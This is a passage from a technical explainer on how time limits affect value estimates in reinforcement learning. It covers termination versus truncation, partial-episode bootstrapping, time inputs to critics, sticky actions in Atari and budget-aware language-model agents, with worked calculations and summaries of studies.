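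A short calculation shows how much a constant can be off. The pole earns 1 for each step it stays up, so an agent that never drops it has a return of k with k steps left and no discounting. With a discount of 0.99, the return is

$$\frac{1 - 0.99^k}{1 - 0.99}$$

The true discounted value is almost exactly 100 with 1,000 steps left, 95 with 300 left, 63 with 100 left and 1 on the last step. The average over the whole episode is about 90. An estimate of 90 is therefore within 10 of the true value for the first 700 steps and becomes badly wrong only near the end. Without discounting, the average is 500.5, which is about 500 too low at the start and 500 too high at the end.

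Bootstrapping gives a different constant, and without discounting the difference is large. If the critic has the same estimate V at every step, the one-step target is 1 + V on 999 of the 1,000 steps and 1 on the last. The average target equals the estimate when V = 1 + 0.999V, which gives V = 1,000. The critic then predicts the whole episode's reward even one step before the end. That prediction would be correct if the episode had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending at every step, but the deadline is fixed. With a discount of 0.99, the constant is 91, close to the true average of 90. PPO usually combines one-step targets with longer ones, so its constant can fall between the one-step result and the true average.

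These errors can also affect the policy. With V = 1,000, the TD error on the last step is 1 − 1,000 = −999, although the agent did nothing wrong. Training would make the agent's action on that step less likely. With a discount of 0.99, the error would be about −90.

### Policies that adapt to the time left

In Pardo and colleagues' Queue of Cars problem, an agent should change its behaviour as the deadline approaches. It drives a car stuck behind a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it forward one slot half the time, or overtake. Overtaking moves the car forward 80% of the time, but 10% of the time it causes a collision that ends the episode. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and nothing otherwise.

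Consider a car one slot from the exit, without discounting. With one step left, staying in the queue succeeds with probability 0.5 and overtaking with 0.8, so the agent should overtake. With two steps left, it can stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails:

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$$

If it overtakes at once and tries again when it neither advances nor crashes, the probability is

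$$0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$$

So waiting is now slightly better. With three steps left, its advantage grows, at 0.95 against 0.89. The correct value one slot from the exit rises from 0.8 with one step left to 0.9 with two and 0.95 with three, and the best action changes to waiting.

A PPO agent with a clock learned to choose between the two actions based on its position and the time left. Agents without a clock could only learn a mixture of safe and dangerous actions for each position. Their strategies were suboptimal and varied with the random seed.

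In their broadest comparison, Pardo and colleagues trained PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on nine simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments. They used ten random seeds per task. Episodes were limited to 1,000 steps, except in Reacher, where the limit was 50. The results are total rewards, which measure the policies rather than the value estimates.

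With a discount of 0.99, the versions with and without a clock often did equally well at first. Then the version without a clock stopped improving, for example in Walker2d and Humanoid, where the agent controls a simulated walking body. Pardo and colleagues attribute this to the agent reaching the time limit more often as it gets better at not falling, which gives similar situations inconsistent returns.

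Without discounting, the version without a clock often diverged drastically. Pardo and colleagues attribute this mainly to larger conflicts between returns, which fits the pendulum calculation, where the constant estimate was wrong by hundreds. *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019) analyzes a related case, Q-learning with a network that has separate output weights for each time step but shares the rest. For tasks with a deadline, it proves convergence for every discount factor up to and including 1, which it could not do for tasks without one. The proof is recursive, much like backward induction. The result applies to a different algorithm and to very wide networks, so it doesn't show that a clock will always stabilize PPO.

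A clock also changed how agents moved. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earns rewards for moving forward and for staying upright. In 300-step episodes, agents with a clock learned to throw themselves forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The jump would end in a fall if the episode continued. Agents without a clock didn't learn this, and when trained without discounting, they learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

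### Why agents without a clock often do well

Despite these failures, many agents perform reasonably well without knowing the time. Pardo and colleagues suggest several explanations, each with a different consequence for the critic's estimates.

Some time limits are so long that agents hardly ever reach them, such as the five-minute limit used for Atari games. If nearly every episode ends for another reason, very few training targets come from the deadline, and it has little effect on the value estimates. This can change as the agent improves, as the results for Walker2d and Humanoid suggest.

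A low discount factor also limits the damage from a hidden time limit. Without access to the time, the pendulum's critic could estimate values to within 10% for the first 700 steps, because rewards more than a few hundred steps away had almost no effect on them, but its estimates in the last hundred steps were badly wrong. A designer who looks only at the agent's score could easily miss this, since balancing a pole takes the same movements at any time.

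In other tasks, the agent rarely sees the same situation with different amounts of time left. For example, an agent that drives through a level at a steady speed always reaches a bridge at about the same moment, so the critic's estimate for the bridge averages over nearly identical remaining times. If the agent reached the bridge much later than usual, the critic would still predict the return for an on-time arrival.

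Agents can also infer the time from other information. Pardo and colleagues mention networks with memory or a sequence of past observations, which may help to some extent, although they consider a direct time input simpler and easier to diagnose. They also mention observation features that correlate with time, such as the distance travelled. During training, a critic can reduce its error by using such a feature, even if moving the agent back to the start would not give it any extra steps. A hidden deadline can therefore lead the critic to rely on distance, or on anything else that changes steadily during the episode.

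## Training cut-offs mistaken for the end of the task

A robot that should keep walking until somebody switches it off has no deadline, but training software still returns it to a starting position after a few hundred or a thousand steps so that it practises in more varied situations. The last state before such a reset is an ordinary one, and the robot would have kept earning reward from there. If the training algorithm treats the reset as the end of the task, the critic learns that no reward follows that state and underestimates its value. When the deadline is real, a critic without a clock can make the opposite error and expect reward that will never come.

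### Termination and truncation

An ending is a termination if no reward can follow it in the task that the agent is supposed to solve. A fall ends a walking task, for example. An ending is a truncation if the run stops for a reason outside the task and reward could still have followed. The one-step targets are

$$y = \begin{cases} R_{t+1} & \text{at a termination} \\ R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) & \text{at every other step, including a truncation} \end{cases}$$

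At a truncation, S<sub>t+1</sub> is the last state the agent reached before the reset.

The distinction that Towers and colleagues draw between state and time fits most cases, but whether an ending is a termination or a truncation depends on the task. *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a post by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives an exception in each direction. If a run ends because a robot left its training area, and the boundary exists only for lack of space, the ending is a truncation, even though it depends on the robot's position. If a deadline is part of the task, reaching it is a termination, even though it depends on time.

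Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as a termination, the agent can take the last corner so fast that it would crash just after the line, because it has no reward to lose there. If the finish counts as a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slightly slower before the line. Either policy can be right, so the designer has to know whether the agent's task really ends at the finish.

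### A walk cut at 300 steps

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step, never falls, and is reset to the start every 300 steps. The discount factor is 0.99, and all states look alike to the critic, so it has only one number V to learn. Without resets, the discounted return from any state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so V should be 100.

An algorithm that trains on complete returns and counts nothing after the reset sees a return of 100(1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>) with k steps left, as in the pendulum task. The critic settles on the mean:

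$$\frac{1}{300}\sum_{k=1}^{300}\frac{1-0.99^k}{1-0.99} = 100 - \frac{100}{300}\cdot\frac{0.99\,(1-0.99^{300})}{1-0.99} \approx 100 - 31.4 = 68.6$$

One-step bootstrapping that treats the reset as an ending gives a different answer. Of every 300 targets, 299 are 1 + 0.99V and one is just 1, so the average target equals the estimate when

$$V = 1 + \tfrac{299}{300}\cdot 0.99\,V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{1}{1-0.9867} \approx 75.2$$

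The two numbers differ because only the last one-step target reflects the reset. One step earlier, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 75.2 = 75.4, although the robot collects only 1.99 more before the reset. As in the pendulum task, the estimate would be right if the episode ended at random, here with a 1 in 300 chance at every step. The robot would then have 300 steps left on average, no matter how long it had already walked. On the real schedule, it has 150.5 left on average. Without discounting, the two numbers would equal these averages. Discounting narrows the gap because it gives distant steps little weight.

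If the algorithm also bootstraps at the reset, all 300 targets are 1 + 0.99V, so V = 100. The same correction works for complete returns. With k steps left, the truncated return is 100(1 − 0.99<sup>k</sup>), and adding the discounted value of the last state, 0.99<sup>k</sup> × 100, gives 100 for every k.

The size of the error depends on the length of the episodes:

| Steps per episode | Average truncated return | One-step bootstrapping, reset treated as an ending | Bootstrapping at the reset |
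|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.8 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 300 | 68.6 | 75.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 100 |

The problem can be worse when observations change during an episode. If the robot also sees how far it has walked, the critic can use distance as a clock, as it can with a hidden deadline, and give large distances low values. But moving the robot further along the track would not reduce its reward in the real task. The training software created this spurious cue, and the critic learned it by fitting incorrect targets. With bootstrapping at the reset, the targets no longer fall as the reset approaches, so relying on distance does not help the critic fit them.

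### Partial-episode bootstrapping

Pardo and colleagues call the correction partial-episode bootstrapping. It rests on splitting the value of a state into the reward collected before the cut-off at step T and the value of the state reached there:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,R_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1}R_T + \gamma^{T-t}\, v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

An algorithm that treats the cut-off as an ending drops the last term.

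In PPO, the correction has to go into generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which estimates an action's advantage by adding up the TD errors of the current and later steps, with less weight on later ones. The algorithm works backwards through the recorded steps:

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(1-d_t)V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)$$

$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda(1-d_t)(1-c_t)A_{t+1}$$

Here d<sub>t</sub> is 1 at a termination, c<sub>t</sub> is 1 at a truncation, and both are otherwise 0. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. At a truncation, the value of the last state stays in the TD error, but the running sum stops because the next recorded step belongs to a different episode. Code that uses a single flag for both kinds of ending also removes the value at truncations.

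If the critic in the walking example already has the correct estimate of 100 and the code marks the reset as a termination, the last TD error is 1 − 100 = −99, when it should be 0. With λ = 0.95, GAE gives each earlier step 0.9405 times the advantage estimate of the step after it. The estimated advantage is −99 for the last action, about −54 ten steps earlier and −4.6 fifty steps earlier. GAE thus spreads the undeserved penalty seen in the pendulum example from the last action to dozens of earlier ones.

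The recorded data can also stop in the middle of an episode, because PPO updates the networks after a fixed number of steps. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes GPU code for these calculations, distinguishes this case from a truncation. Because the episode hasn't ended, the algorithm bootstraps from the next state, which lies just outside the stored data. At a truncation inside the stored data, the value in the next position belongs to the new episode, so the code has to get the correct value from elsewhere.

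### What short training episodes did to agents

Pardo and colleagues first applied partial-episode bootstrapping to their Two-Goal Gridworld, with its rewards of 50 and 20. Episodes still lasted three steps, but the aim was now to act well without a time limit. With bootstrapping at the cut-off, the Q-learning agent learned to go to the larger goal from every square. Each step away from that goal lowers the value by only about 1.5, so even a distant square has a higher value than the 19 the agent can get from beside the smaller goal. Without bootstrapping, values fall so steeply with distance that an agent four steps from the larger goal and one step from the smaller one goes to the smaller one.

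Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d in 300-step episodes with a discount of 0.99, and tested them in episodes of up to a million steps. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping significantly outperformed standard PPO agents trained with either 300-step or 1,000-step episodes. In a separate demonstration, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

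The test score was the discounted sum of rewards, which is a poor measure of endurance. With a constant reward and a discount of 0.99, the first 300 steps make up 95% of the total. Standard PPO agents trained on 300-step episodes were therefore scored mostly on the period they had trained for, and they still did worse. This suggests that treating the reset as an ending harmed learning in general, not just behaviour after step 300. The two-hour run is better evidence of what happens beyond the training limit, but it shows only what one kind of agent managed, without a success rate.

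The Infinite Cube Pusher has no natural ending. A ball pushes a cube to a target, the agent earns 1, and a new target appears at random. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. Agents with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than those without it. If each target takes 40 steps and the discount is 0.99, the true value just after reaching one is about 2.0. But a 50-step episode would have only 10 steps left, so the return up to the cut-off would be 0. A critic trained on such returns would learn a value of about 0 just after the first target.

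The last experiment used a gridworld in which the agent loses 1 at every step until it reaches a goal, with a limit of 200 steps. Zhang and Sutton had found in 2017 that Q-learning did much worse on this task with a large store of past experience, and Pardo and colleagues reproduced the result over 30 seeds. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the agent learned much faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference.

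When rewards are negative, treating a cut-off as an ending makes values too high. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, a square 60 steps from the goal has a true value of −60, but a cut-off there gives a target of −1. Squares where the agent often ran out of time therefore look better than they are. According to Pardo and colleagues, the harm arises because an untrained agent often runs out of time, and a large store of past experience keeps those false endings long after the agent has improved.

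### What the single "done" flag hid

For years, most researchers used environments through OpenAI Gym, whose step function returned a single flag, "done", that told the training program to reset the environment. Gym recorded whether a time limit was the cause only in a separate dictionary of extra information. Many programs also used "done" to compute the value target, so they set the future value to 0 at every time limit. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that even the popular Stable-Baselines library did not distinguish time limits from other endings. Another implementation, Spinning Up, avoided the problem by counting the steps itself.

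The Farama Foundation's *v0.25.0 Release notes* for Gym state that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning were incorrect for this reason, but give no count. The later post reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial", TensorFlow Agents, handled time limits correctly. Its environments return a discount factor instead of "done", so the number that the algorithm multiplies by already reflects whether the task ended or was cut off.

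From version 0.26, Gym's step function returned two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The maintainers decided against packing the extra information into the old flag, because old programs would have kept running with the same mistake. The new interface breaks those programs, so their developers have to look at the problem. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target as the reward plus the discounted next value multiplied by (1 − terminated). If the robot falls on the same step that the run reaches its time limit, both flags are true and this formula correctly leaves out the next value.

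A program can treat a training cut-off as the end of the task even if it has separate "terminated" and "truncated" flags. This happens when a custom environment returns "terminated" because the step counter ran out, or when the program combines the two flags with "or" before calculating the target.

### Automatic resets

A program that records an episode as truncated still needs the final observation to estimate the value of the last state. This observation is easy to lose when many copies of an environment run in parallel, because the software resets each copy as soon as its episode ends.

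In Gymnasium's same-step mode, the reset happens inside the step that ends the episode. The program receives the new episode's first observation in place of the usual next observation, and the final observation goes into the dictionary of extra information. pseudo-rnd-thoughts explains in *The Value of Autoresetting* that the program has to run the stored observation through the critic separately. If it bootstraps from the ordinary next observation instead, it uses the value of a starting state. For a robot cut off at full speed, this trains the critic as if the robot had suddenly returned to a standstill.

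The current default, next-step mode, delays the reset. The program receives the final observation in the usual place, so it can bootstrap from it without special handling. On the following step, the environment ignores the agent's action, resets, and returns a reward of 0. This step is not a real transition, so the program must exclude it from training. If the program included it, the 300-step example would have 300 correct targets of 1 + 0.99V and one false target of 0.99V, and the estimate would be 99.7 instead of 100. The error would be larger in tasks where starting states are worth much more or much less than final ones.

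Some old software made the correction impossible. Gym versions before 0.22 did not return final observations in parallel runs, so PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, TorchRL, fills the gap with "not a number" markers, according to its documentation. Programmers can also leave out the correction deliberately. The Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* on automatic resets mentions that they can ignore the final observation if they accept the resulting value error.

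### How much correct handling matters

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and truncation "the most consequential implementation detail", but the largest experiment on the question found no effect. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated movement tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, to compare over 50 design choices. One group of experiments varied the discount factor, the number of times each action was repeated, and the treatment of episodes that hit the time limit. The discount factor mattered a great deal, but the treatment of time limits did not seem to affect performance. Andrychowicz and colleagues think this is probably because the limit was 1,000 steps, and they advise against special handling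 when limits are that long.

Their correction, unlike Pardo and colleagues', sets the advantage of the final step to 0 and its value target to the critic's current estimate. It therefore ignores the last reward, but it doesn't need the final observation. This difference is unlikely to explain the null result, because their correction also removes the bias. In the walking example, 299 targets are 1 + 0.99V and one is V, so the estimate is still 100.

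The long limit is a plausible explanation, since the estimate in the table is only about 9% too low for 1,000-step episodes. But two other studies found clear benefits with limits of the same length. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) trained simulated robots with TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that learns action values from stored experience. Over ten runs per task, bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit significantly improved performance, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily than robots that fall over.

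Rudin and colleagues trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once with PPO, in episodes of up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. When an episode timed out, they added the critic's estimate of the last state's value to the final reward. This raised the total reward by about 10% to 20% on both flat and rough ground and greatly reduced the critic's loss, although the robots could learn to walk without the change.

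Differences in training may partly explain the disagreement. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained each agent for one or two million steps, spread by default over 256 parallel environments, so each environment could reach the time limit at most three times in the shorter runs and seven in the longer ones. In Rudin and colleagues' standard setup, each robot takes 36,000 steps and can reach the time limit 36 times. Errors in the critic also affect TD3 more, because it adjusts its policy directly towards actions with higher estimated values. No study has varied these factors together, so this explanation is still a guess. The studies also measured performance differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues used average reward throughout training, which favours fast learning.

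Of the three studies, only Rudin and colleagues' measures the critic. It reports the critic's loss, which is not a direct measure of accuracy because it can fall sharply when the critic's predictions change fairly little. In the walking example with 1,000-step episodes, the critic's constant estimate is 91. The squared error is about 8,100 on the last step and about 0.01 on every other step, so the last step produces nearly all of the loss. Bootstrapping at the reset reduces the loss to 0 but changes the estimate by only 9.

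The effect can be much larger when the agent's own behaviour determines when a run is cut off. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a human expert can stop a robot early, and the algorithm fine-tunes an existing policy to need fewer stops. When the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the policy learned to avoid stops even though the reward for doing so was always zero. A stop removed the future reward the policy would have earned afterwards, and this loss outweighed the incentive to stay close to the original policy. Stops became rarer, but the success rate collapsed. The remedy was to treat each stop as a truncation and keep the next state in the critic's target.

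### When there is no reliable estimate to bootstrap from

Bootstrapping at a cut-off replaces a missing reward with a prediction, which may be wrong. If training never continues past step 300, the critic's estimate for the state at step 300 is a guess based on similar-looking states from earlier in the episode. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable estimates and that short episodes from a fixed start may never reach large parts of the environment. They recommend varying the starting states.

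*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) reports a case in which such guesses did harm. The paper uses recorded episodes to estimate how well a robot arm's policy works, and some of those episodes ran out of time before the robot finished. Bootstrapping raises the values of states in these episodes if they resemble states from successful ones. This helped with policies that often recover from mistakes, because the robot might well have succeeded with more time. For other policies, it made the estimates too optimistic, because low values were correct for some of the unfinished episodes.

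*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a critic before PPO begins, using episodes that run past their normal limit of T steps. The critic's targets then contain only rewards that the agent received, with no guess about later ones. If no reward exceeds r<sub>max</sub>, the discounted reward missing after n extra steps is at most r<sub>max</sub>γ<sup>n</sup>/(1 − γ) for any state before step T. In the walking example, 459 extra steps keep this error below 1 out of a possible 100, but each 300-step episode then takes 759 steps to record, about two and a half times as many.

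## Agents that are given a clock or can infer the time

A clock improves a critic's estimates in a task with a real deadline, but only while the deadline stays where it was in training.

### How time reaches the critic

The simplest way to give an agent the time is to add it to the input. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, to each observation. A designer can also supply the number of steps or frames since the start, and an on-screen game timer can have the same effect. An agent with memory can count the steps itself. Language-model agents usually receive a transcript of their earlier turns, so a critic that reads the transcript can count the turns.

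An observation that changes steadily can replace a clock, but only while the agent's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step, the discount is 0.99, and every episode stops after 1,000 steps with no reward afterwards. A robot that runs 0.04 metres per step reaches the 39.6-metre mark with 10 steps left, where the correct value is about 9.6. After more training it runs 0.05 metres per step and reaches the same mark with 208 steps left, where the correct value is about 87.6. A critic that infers the time from distance has to relearn these values whenever the robot's speed changes. If the robot slows down after training, perhaps on rough ground, the critic's estimates are too high.

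### Elapsed time and remaining time

If the time limit never changes, the number of steps taken determines the number left, so a critic can learn the same estimates from either. Pardo and colleagues note that the elapsed time is then sufficient and that the agent could measure it itself. They gave the agent the remaining time because it also works when the limit varies.

Suppose half of the robot's training episodes stop at step 500 and the other half at step 1,000. At step 490, the robot has either 10 steps left, with a value of 9.6, or 510 steps left, with a value of 99.4. A critic that receives only the elapsed time can't distinguish the two cases. If it trains on complete returns, it learns the average, 54.5.

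The two clocks also lead to different predictions if the limit changes after training. The table shows what three critics would predict for the robot if each had learned the correct values for a limit of 1,000 steps.

| New limit | Steps taken | Correct value | Critic given steps taken | Critic given steps left | Critic given fraction of time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 290 | 9.6 | 99.9 | 9.6 | 28.5 |
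| 2,000 | 990 | 100 | 9.6 | about 100 | 99.4 |
| 2,000 | 1,990 | 9.6 | no training data | 9.6 | 4.9 |

The last column matters because programmers often rescale inputs. With 10 of 2,000 steps left, the remaining fraction is 0.5%, which corresponded to 5 steps during training. A remaining-time input like Pardo and colleagues' would cause the same error if the program divided the remaining steps by the new limit.

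### When the limit is lifted

Without a time limit, the robot's discounted return is 100 at every step. If the designers remove the limit but leave the clock running, a critic that was accurate in training still estimates the return as 100 × (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>), or about 9.6, when the clock shows 10 steps left, which is less than a tenth of the correct value.

The mistake doesn't show up in the TD errors before the old deadline. With 9 steps left the estimate is 8.65, and 1 + 0.99 × 8.65 gives 9.56, which is the estimate with 10 steps left. The estimates are consistent in this way at every step until the deadline, so the TD error is 0. They conflict with the observed rewards only when the robot keeps earning reward past the deadline. By then the clock input is outside the range used in training, and the critic's output is an extrapolation.

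One possible repair is to hold the clock at a high number of steps left. With 500 steps left, the critic's estimate is 99.3, close to the correct 100. But if every training episode began at the same place and stopped at step 1,000, the training data included no robot far along the track with 500 steps left, so the critic's estimate for that combination may be poor.

These figures follow from the definition of the return. Pardo and colleagues' pendulum critic learned a curve of this shape, but they did not test it with the time limit removed.

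### The Hopper's final jump

Pardo and colleagues' Hopper agents show the corresponding failure in behaviour by leaping just before the cut-off in a "photo finish". The simulator ends an episode early if the robot's height drops below 0.7 metres, but a fall after the final step carries no penalty.

A robot needs to know how much time is left to judge whether a leap that ends in a fall is worthwhile. In a simplified example, staying upright earns 1 per step, and a leap takes 10 steps and earns 3 more than hopping would. Ignoring discounting, the leap is worthwhile if fewer than 13 steps remain when it starts, because the fall then loses less than 3. With no time limit, the robot would lose all the reward it could have earned after the fall.

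If somebody removed the time limit but left the clock running, the Hopper would presumably still leap and fall. The critic's low estimate would then be roughly right, because the policy's response to the clock would cause the loss, as with the agent that runs for the exit when the coin counter is high. Someone who only compared estimates with returns could conclude that the critic had adapted well to the new conditions. Pardo and colleagues measured the Hopper's movements and scores, but the value estimates they plotted are for the pendulum.

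### Value baselines with time built in

Some designers deliberately include the time as an input to the baseline, the value estimate that an algorithm subtracts from the observed return to estimate the advantage. Returns usually shrink as a fixed time limit approaches. A baseline with this input can account for that and make the policy's updates less noisy.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) used the same linear baseline for all its batch gradient-based algorithms. The baseline was a weighted sum of these features, where s is the list of state variables and s ⊙ s contains their squares:

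$$\phi_{s,t} = \left(s,\; s \odot s,\; 0.01t,\; (0.01t)^2,\; (0.01t)^3,\; 1\right)$$

Most tasks had a horizon of 500 steps and a discount of 0.99. Here t is the elapsed time, a reasonable choice because each task had a fixed time limit.

A cubic curve can follow a falling return quite well inside the training range but be badly wrong outside it. For the robot that earns 1 per step, with 500-step episodes and a state that always looks the same, only the time features matter. The best least-squares fit to its returns gives about 13 at step 490, close to the correct 9.6. At step 600 it gives about −90, and at step 1,000 about −1,100, although the correct value without a limit is 100. These errors are harmless while the baseline is used only for training at the original limit, but they would matter if training continued with longer episodes or if somebody read the baseline as a forecast.

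### Memorized action sequences

An agent that always follows the same route, like the one in Watch the Time, can also choose its actions from the time alone, without using its observation. Pardo and colleagues call this fixed sequence of actions an open-loop policy and note that it can be optimal if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random.

Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of test games, originally met both conditions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) used an algorithm called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute stores a value for every sequence of actions and screens it has experienced, follows the best sequence found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action at a given point only once to learn exactly what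 it leads to.

After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. In Space Invaders it scored 1,432, against 673 for DQN. It did worse than DQN in the other three games tested and almost failed at Freeway. But an earlier comparison with a different protocol found that the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

The study proposes sticky actions as a remedy. At each time step, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A new command takes effect a third of a frame late on average, which is a small disturbance for a player who watches the screen. For a memorized sequence, small delays add up. The chance that ten changes of action all take effect exactly on time is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6%. After a delay, the game may be in a situation that the memorized moves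 don't fit.

With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN scored 3,123 and 687, nearly the same as before. The paper also considered replacing actions with random ones but warned that this could interfere too much with the agent. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can throw the player off the pyramid, but with sticky actions the agent can cancel a move before it reaches the edge.

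Random starts are a weaker remedy. A common method begins each test game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. This shifts the game relative to the agent's step count, so one fixed list of actions no longer fits every game, but everything after the start remains deterministic. According to the study, methods like the Brute still perform well under this protocol, and the idle steps have no effect in Freeway. Starting from points in recorded human games has the same weakness and also changes the possible return. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it starts late in the game.

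*Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for Atari agents, turned sticky actions on by default. These typically lowered scores, but Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, still outperformed DQN. *First return, then explore* (2020) noted that many papers still used idle starts, and tested its own method, Go-Explore, with both sticky actions and idle starts.

All these tests measure scores, so they can expose a policy that memorizes but may miss a critic that relies on the time. Sticky actions change the player's exact position at step 1,000, but a typical game may still be at about the same stage by then. The step count therefore remains a useful predictor of the return, and training does little to discourage a critic from using it.

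### Varied limits and displayed budgets

Training with many different time limits weakens the connection between elapsed and remaining time. If the robot passes the 25-metre mark sometimes with 10 steps left and sometimes with 500, the critic can no longer infer from distance when the episode will end. It then needs the remaining time as an input, or it can only average over the limits, as it did at step 490. When the limits vary and the remaining time is an input, the critic is trained on the same position at many clock readings, which also makes it safer to hold the clock at a high reading after training.

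Recent work has studied language-model agents with step and token budgets. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with one fixed budget lost their advantage over untrained agents when the budget was tight. They gave each model eight attempts per task in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle. With the full 70 turns, a trained four-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of tasks, against 61.6% for the untrained one. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 28.7%, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 30.3%.

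The proposed remedy, BudgetMix, draws a turn budget between 10% and 100% of the maximum for each group of training runs and states the total and remaining turns in the prompt. The FrozenLake figures rose to 73.5% with all the turns and 37.6% with a quarter of them. Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat fixed-budget training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the budget and 4.0 at three quarters. None of these tests used more turns than the largest training budget.

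In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents on six budget sizes per setting and also tested them on larger budgets. They told the agents their total and remaining budget on every turn. The better reward schemes also improved success at budgets not used in training. On a harder set of tasks, the larger model's success within budget kept rising as the budget grew past 29 steps, the largest used in training.

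Their comparison also shows that displaying a budget is not enough to make agents adapt to it. One group saw the same figures but received a reward that ignored overspending, and these agents spent about the same amount whatever the budget. Agents adapted when overspending reduced their reward, making about 1.9 calls to other programs per step with 10 steps available and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have examined a trained critic's value estimates in language-model agents that were shown a step or token budget. Zhu and colleagues' experiments include PPO, which trains a critic, but they report success rates and the quality of individual actions. Lamb and colleagues used no critic and compared each run with the average of its group. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that estimates values for whole turns and single tokens, but they judged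 it by task success and did not study displayed budgets.

The closest evidence comes from *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which recorded five language models doing four kinds of task. It then replayed each run to the same model turn by turn, with a summary of the resources used so far, and asked how much more the model would need or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that failed, the models still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. These are prompted forecasts of resource use and success, so they don't establish how a trained critic would react to the same figures.

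A designer can also keep the budget out of the value estimate. In Li, Deng and colleagues' *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), a language model scores how close each partial solution is to an answer, and a separate formula decides which one to continue. The formula raises each score to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget left, and selects each partial solution with probability proportional to the result. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the probabilities are 57% and 43% with the full budget, and about 95% and 5% with a tenth of it left. The scores can stay the same when the budget changes, but a score of 0.8 then doesn't indicate whether the remaining budget is enough to finish.

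## Testing whether a value estimate depends on a cue

In ordinary play, the clock, the distance travelled and the scenery all change together, so a critic's estimate that falls near the end of an episode may depend on any of them. A saliency map suggests likely cues, and tracing the estimate back to features inside the network narrows the search further. But only changing a cue while holding everything else fixed can show that the estimate depends on it.

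### Saliency maps of the value output

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of the value estimate with respect to each pixel, as in Zahavy and colleagues' study of DQN. In an actor-critic agent, the experimenter has to take this gradient from the critic's output, because the policy may depend on other parts of the screen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) found that the actor and the critic were generally most sensitive to very different regions. In Breakout, for example, the critic's map came to highlight the upper left corner of the brick wall, where the agent dug its tunnel, while the actor's map highlighted the ball and paddle. A code notebook that Greydanus (2017) published under the same title calculates the two gradients separately.

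Gradients can mislead even in a simple case, such as the earlier critic whose display showed ten times the real progress. Its weights were 1/101 for progress and 10/101 for the display, so the gradient is ten times as large for the display as for progress. But the display contributes a hundred times as much to the estimate, because its numbers are also ten times as large. Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes. Making a 4 on the score display slightly brighter might hardly affect the estimate, although replacing it with a 9 could change it a lot.

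Greydanus and colleagues therefore removed information from one patch of the image at a time. They blended the current frame I<sub>t</sub> with a blurred copy A(I<sub>t</sub>):

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

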